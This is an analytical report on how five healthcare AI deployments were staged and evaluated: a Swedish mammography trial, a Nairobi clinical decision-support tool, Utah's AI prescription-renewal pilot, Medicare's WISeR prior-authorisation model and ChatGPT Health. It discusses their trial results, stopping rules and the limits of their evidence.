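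The halting rule was fairly loose. At its threshold of three per 1,000, radiologists would have found about 120 cancers among the 40,000 women in the AI group instead of about 200, and the researchers checked only once, after all those women had attended. For an earlier warning, they relied on the clinic's routine quality reports, where a fall in the share of women called back below the usual 2.1% could mean that radiologists were missing cancers.

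The halting rule also covered only one kind of harm, and under it every extra cancer found counted in the AI's favour. Radiologists found 60 in situ cancers with AI and 38 without. These cancers have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some would never have harmed the woman, so finding more of them may lead to unnecessary treatment.

The main outcome, the rate of interval cancers (those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round), took two more years to measure. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The team had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for less reading. The upper end of the confidence interval, 18% more, is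 just inside that limit.

The trial therefore rules out a large increase in interval cancers but does not establish a decrease. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer (82 instead of 93), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that AI improved sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Sensitivity was also higher for invasive cancers, so harmless in situ cancers are unlikely to explain the improvement. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups.

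The researchers had worried that radiologists reading alone would send more images to consensus meetings, where two colleagues discuss difficult cases, but the share of images sent did not change.

In May 2025, eight months before the MASAI trial's main result appeared, Sjödin (2025) listed at least six Swedish regions that were going to introduce AI-supported mammography. Many had started by the time the trial ended. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Lund University that it is fairly easy to get started, because a region only has to connect the software to its existing systems. That also makes it easy to skip local checks. MASAI used one reading centre, one make of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists, while *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports large differences between machines. Lång and colleagues wrote that hospitals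 would need a system for monitoring the algorithm. They are also keeping the trial's images to test later versions of it.

Norway is running a trial before deciding whether to adopt AI in breast screening. By December 2025, it had recruited about 57,000 of a planned 140,000 women, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health (FHI, 2025). One region began in November 2024 and a second ten months later, with a pilot in a third due in January 2026. The Norwegian researchers ask for consent, and 79% of women give it. In Sweden, women learned of the trial from their invitation and could opt out, but only 127 of the first 80,160 did. The Swedish trial therefore represents the women who attend screening more completely, but some participants may not have read the invitation.

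### A second pair of eyes in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a supervised internship see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, sends their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which checks them for mistakes. Penda introduced the tool in more steps than any other organisation covered here. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the rollout.

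The first version, in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Penda's quality team checked 100 cases and found no harmful advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits. The second version checks the notes automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before they continue, but they don't have to change their decision. In testing before launch, acknowledging one red alert could make the software check a half-written note and produce another red alert, so engineers changed what triggers a check.

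From 30 January 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran silently, without showing its alerts. The comparison soon showed that clinicians who could see the alerts were hardly acting on them, although Penda's reviewers considered most of the alerts good. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved.

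Penda responded by naming a colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coaching clinicians individually and telling each how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the silent group. Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer of the mistakes that cause red alerts.

Penda's staff discovered a second fault by watching clinicians work. The software slowed down as more clinicians used it at once, and its advice often arrived too late to be useful. Tests before launch had not revealed this. Engineers rewrote the code, and the average response time fell to less than three seconds.

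The study covered 39,849 visits. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI in the first month | Reduction with AI from March to mid-April |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough that they could have been due to chance. Later, diagnostic errors affected about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it. Korom and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the coaching, but by March the clinicians also had faster software and a month of practice, which may also have helped. Either way, a manager who had judged the tool after four weeks might well have dropped it as useless.

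OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. They based their ratings on the notes alone, and a tool that prompts fuller notes can improve the ratings more than the care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with AI and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

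Four days after the study ended, a separate trial began to test whether patients did better with AI. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinical officers. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned referral or a missed diagnosis. There were 102 failures among 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 among 4,654 without it (2.0%).

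After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Kim reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw number of failures was slightly higher with AI. Adjustment makes sense because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without. But the result favors AI only after adjustment, so it is weak evidence of a benefit.

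The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, but few tools could reduce failures that much. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Kim that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The organisers decided not to extend theirs. The trial had a safety board, which reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend a suspension. The researchers set no formal rule for stopping early for benefit, reasoning that the tool only advises clinicians.

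That reasoning relies heavily on the clinicians' judgement. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and considered 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 716 cases. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason for its weaker results.

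Penda took these steps voluntarily. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided the product was outside its remit. Mateen, who works for PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, said in July 2026 that he was working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. It costs about four cents per patient, and in the trial it cut spending on antibiotics by about 15 cents. Wider use of such a cheap tool is defensible when there is no sign of serious harm, and it could also answer the open question. Penda alone has about 400,000 visits a year, so if clinics started using the tool in random order and followed up their patients, they could reach 139,000 fairly quickly.

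### Prescription renewals in Utah

The US company Doctronic's AI system questions patients and renews their existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew addictive medicines. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws do not normally let an AI program handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements under its sandbox programme. The article also reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

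Utah's pilot of AI-driven prescription renewals began in January 2026 and has three phases. In the first, a licensed practitioner must authorise every renewal. In the second, the company checks 10% of cases afterwards, and in the third it checks random samples. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), doctors will first check renewals for 250 patients. By the 3/n rule, even finding no serious errors in that group would not rule out a serious error rate of 1%.

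Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91%, and either the first or a second doctor agreed with 97%. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended about two renewals that neither doctor considered appropriate on the information available. It passed 28 requests to a doctor, and reviewers thought it had been too cautious in about nine of those.

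These figures are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention kidney disease, the AI and the doctor may agree and both be wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers this weakness and examines whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record.

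Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company can tune the system to approve more requests, given how often it was too cautious. That may help patients who need their tablets. But the five-month results would then come from an older, more cautious version, and doctors should check the new one just as fully before the second phase begins.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office considered harm to typical users unlikely. It had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most measures of benefit to later phases. Checking safety first is sensible, but it means the AI could be renewing prescriptions by itself before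 anyone knows whether the project achieves Doctronic's stated aim of helping patients take their medicine more reliably.

The strongest objection came from the doctors on Utah's Medical Licensing Board, who called in April for an immediate suspension and complained that they had heard of the pilot only after the system was live. The state replied that it vets each company's safety plan thoroughly. It has since set up a working group with the board and started an independent review of the data. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the board wanted the pilot halted. The board can ask for a halt, but the office that approved the pilot also decides whether to change it. The office says it may require modifications if it observes risks, but does not name an error rate that would trigger them.

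After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a practitioner had to approve each renewal. Headlines about an AI that renews prescriptions without a doctor described what was planned.

### Medicare's approvals in six states

Prior authorisation means an insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. Private insurers in the United States use it routinely, but traditional Medicare, the public insurance for people aged 65 or older and people with disabilities, rarely did. On 1 January 2026, the agency that runs Medicare began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to help review requests for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, knee arthroscopy and skin substitutes.

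The government says these services are prone to fraud or misuse, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, and it wants to save money and spare patients unnecessary treatment. It is also testing whether AI can speed up the approval process. CMS's own *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* gives 31 December 2031 as the pilot's end date. The agency has also said that licensed clinicians, not software, make the final decision to refuse a request.

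Doctors may choose whether to submit a prior authorisation request, according to AAMC's *CMMI Releases New Prior Authorization Model for Medicare*. If they treat the patient without one, a reviewer examines the bill before Medicare pays, so the clinic may not be paid. Patients have less choice. Someone in Ohio could leave traditional Medicare for a private Medicare plan, but those plans already use prior authorisation, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026).

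Reports of delays arrived within months. In April, Senator Cantwell's office published figures from the University of Washington's medical system, where answers to approval requests took 15 to 20 days on average and almost 100 patients were waiting for steroid injections in the spine. The office says approval took one to three days before WISeR, but traditional Medicare rarely required approval then, so it is unclear what that figure measures. An analysis by a Washington Post research service found delays across the six states, according to RISE's *New report*.

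EFF, a digital rights group, sued for the agency's records and released about 1,000 pages. EFF says the records contain evidence of widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients. EFF campaigns against the programme, and complaints cannot show how often harm occurs. But they are an early signal that should prompt the agency to publish its own figures. Think Global Health reported that members of Congress have demanded more data from the agency.

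Limiting the programme to six states protects patients in the other 44, but it started everywhere in those six on the same day. A cautious rollout could have begun with one service in one state and added other services and states only if urgent requests received an answer within a day.

The companies' pay also depends on how much they reduce unnecessary services and Medicare spending, according to *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process*, from ACP, a physicians' association that opposes the model. Savings will show up in the accounts almost at once, but the harm to a patient who waits three weeks in pain will go unrecorded unless somebody measures it.

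Medicare introduced a new approval requirement at the same time as the AI that helps carry it out, so a comparison with other states can show only their combined effect. If patients wait longer in Texas than in a state outside the pilot, the requirement may be the cause, and staff without AI might have been even slower. To learn the effect of the AI, the agency would have to compare it with human reviewers who handle the same kinds of request.

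### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. It lets people in the United States connect their medical records to the chatbot and ask about their health. OpenAI first gave access to a small group of early users and left out the European Union, Switzerland and the United Kingdom (Pye, 2026, *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*).

By then, the ordinary version of ChatGPT had been answering medical questions from anyone for three years. Medical Brief's *ChatGPT Health fails to ID emergencies* reports that more than 40 million people a day ask it for health advice. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) attributes a similar figure to ChatGPT Health itself, which seems unlikely because only early users had access to that product.

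Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York published the first independent safety test on 23 February, less than seven weeks after the launch. They wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine and presented each in 16 variants, which gave 960 answers. Three physicians had independently judged how urgently each patient needed care. The chatbot did well with cases of moderate urgency, but it rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

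The chatbot recognised classic emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. It often underestimated others, including diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and the early signs of respiratory failure. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the odds of a less urgent recommendation were nearly 12 times as high when a case played down the symptoms. Race and gender made no significant difference. Warnings about suicide appeared inconsistently, sometimes in lower-risk cases but not in higher-risk ones.

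The 960 answers come from only 60 stories, so the percentage for emergencies depends on fairly few of them. Clinicians wrote the stories, and real users may leave out more information, as they did in the Oxford chatbot study. The test covered the product's first weeks, and OpenAI updates its models often. The result still matters because people were already using the product at the time.

OpenAI reported that scores on HealthBench, its benchmark for health questions, doubled between GPT-4o and a later model, o3, and it presented the Penda study as evidence from real care. But Penda's tool advised trained clinicians who had examined the patient, so the study provides little evidence about someone who is alone at home with chest pain and a phone. In the same text, OpenAI describes a wide gap between what models can do and how people use them, which is a good reason to test a health chatbot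 with members of the public before release.

A small group of early users counts as a first stage only if the company announces what it will measure and which result would lead it to admit more people. OpenAI, for example, could have run a test like the Icahn researchers' and published the result before it widened access.

### How it looks to nurses

Hospitals often give staff new AI tools without any such plan. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a November report from the AI Now Institute, describes an "experimental push" by AI companies to bring an unprecedented number of tools into patient care. Wells and Park held focus groups with nurses, listed the tools that nurses encounter and examined three closely: one for scheduling shifts, one for monitoring patients and one for help with charts. They conclude that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools and do not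 tell them who is responsible when a tool makes a mistake.

The report opens with a fictional nurse whose shift combines the experiences of real nurses. She deals with at least eight kinds of AI in twelve hours. All week she has failed to find anyone who can override the scheduling software, and she spends much of the night correcting AI-written summaries.

AI Now is an advocacy organisation as well as a research institute. Wells (2026), in *Expanding our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*, calls the institute's health care work "action-oriented" and presents AI mainly as a danger to patients, workers and public oversight. Focus groups can reveal problems that managers overlook, but not how common those problems are. A composite character also makes it easy to combine every bad experience into one night.

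The report still identifies a problem that the usual staged roll-out misses. Each tool may pass its own pilot while nurses have to cope with all of them together. If eight tools each interrupt a nurse five times a shift, she is interrupted 40 times, even though every vendor can truthfully call its own alerts infrequent. To catch this, a hospital would have to count interruptions per nurse as well as per product. Penda found the slow responses by sitting with clinicians while they worked, which shows the value of listening to staff at this stage.

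### What the cases can show about staging

| | Staged by | Main measure | Condition for stopping | Surprise | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One reading centre, half the women | Cancers found and missed | Three cancers found per 1,000 women, checked after 80,000 | No increase in consensus meetings | Many Swedish regions began using AI |
| Penda | Two versions, then half the clinicians | Errors in notes, later treatment failures | Safety board could recommend suspension | Ignored alerts and slow responses | Faster software and coaching |
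| Utah | Share of renewals that doctors check | Agreement with doctors | State may require changes | Medical board's objection | Working group and independent review |
| WISeR | Six states | Services and spending reduced | Fixed end in 2031 | Long waits for approval | Congress members demanded data |
| ChatGPT Health | Early users first | OpenAI's benchmark | OpenAI decides | Half of emergencies underrated | Unclear |

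The table can't show whether careful staging caused the better results, because nobody assigned these organisations at random to go slowly or quickly. Lund University and Penda had good records, ethics approval and an interest in measuring results, so they might have noticed problems under almost any plan. The software also did very different jobs. Marking a mammogram for a radiologist is easier to do safely than advising a stranger about chest pain, so MASAI would probably have looked better than ChatGPT Health even if Sweden had introduced it everywhere at once.

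Comparisons within a single case are more informative. At Penda, the clinics and the tool were largely the same before and after the changes, and the silent group showed what happened without them. If every clinician had received the tool on the first day, Penda would have had no such group and might have mistaken ignored alerts for normal use. But the slow responses appeared only when many clinicians used the software at once, so a smaller first step in two clinics could have missed them.

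When an AI tool works, staging also delays its benefits for some patients, as happened in the MASAI trial. Over the whole trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Among the roughly 53,000 women in the control group, AI might have found about 74 more cancers at screening. Some would have been harmless, but others will have grown in the meantime. The researchers needed the control group to learn this.

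Organisations can also easily move on before they have the evidence. Swedish regions planned to adopt AI before the results on interval cancers were known, and Penda's partners want to spread a tool whose effect on patients remains uncertain. Both decisions may turn out well, but neither depended on the main result. Utah has so far been stricter, since after seven months doctors still had to approve every renewal.

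None of the five can show whether patients fare better under a staged introduction than under a quick one. Testing that would require introducing the same software both ways and randomly choosing which places go slowly. Swedish regions that have not yet started could still do this at little cost. Half could switch the software on as soon as it is connected, and half could first run it silently on their own machines for three months. All of them would need to count interval cancers in the same way.
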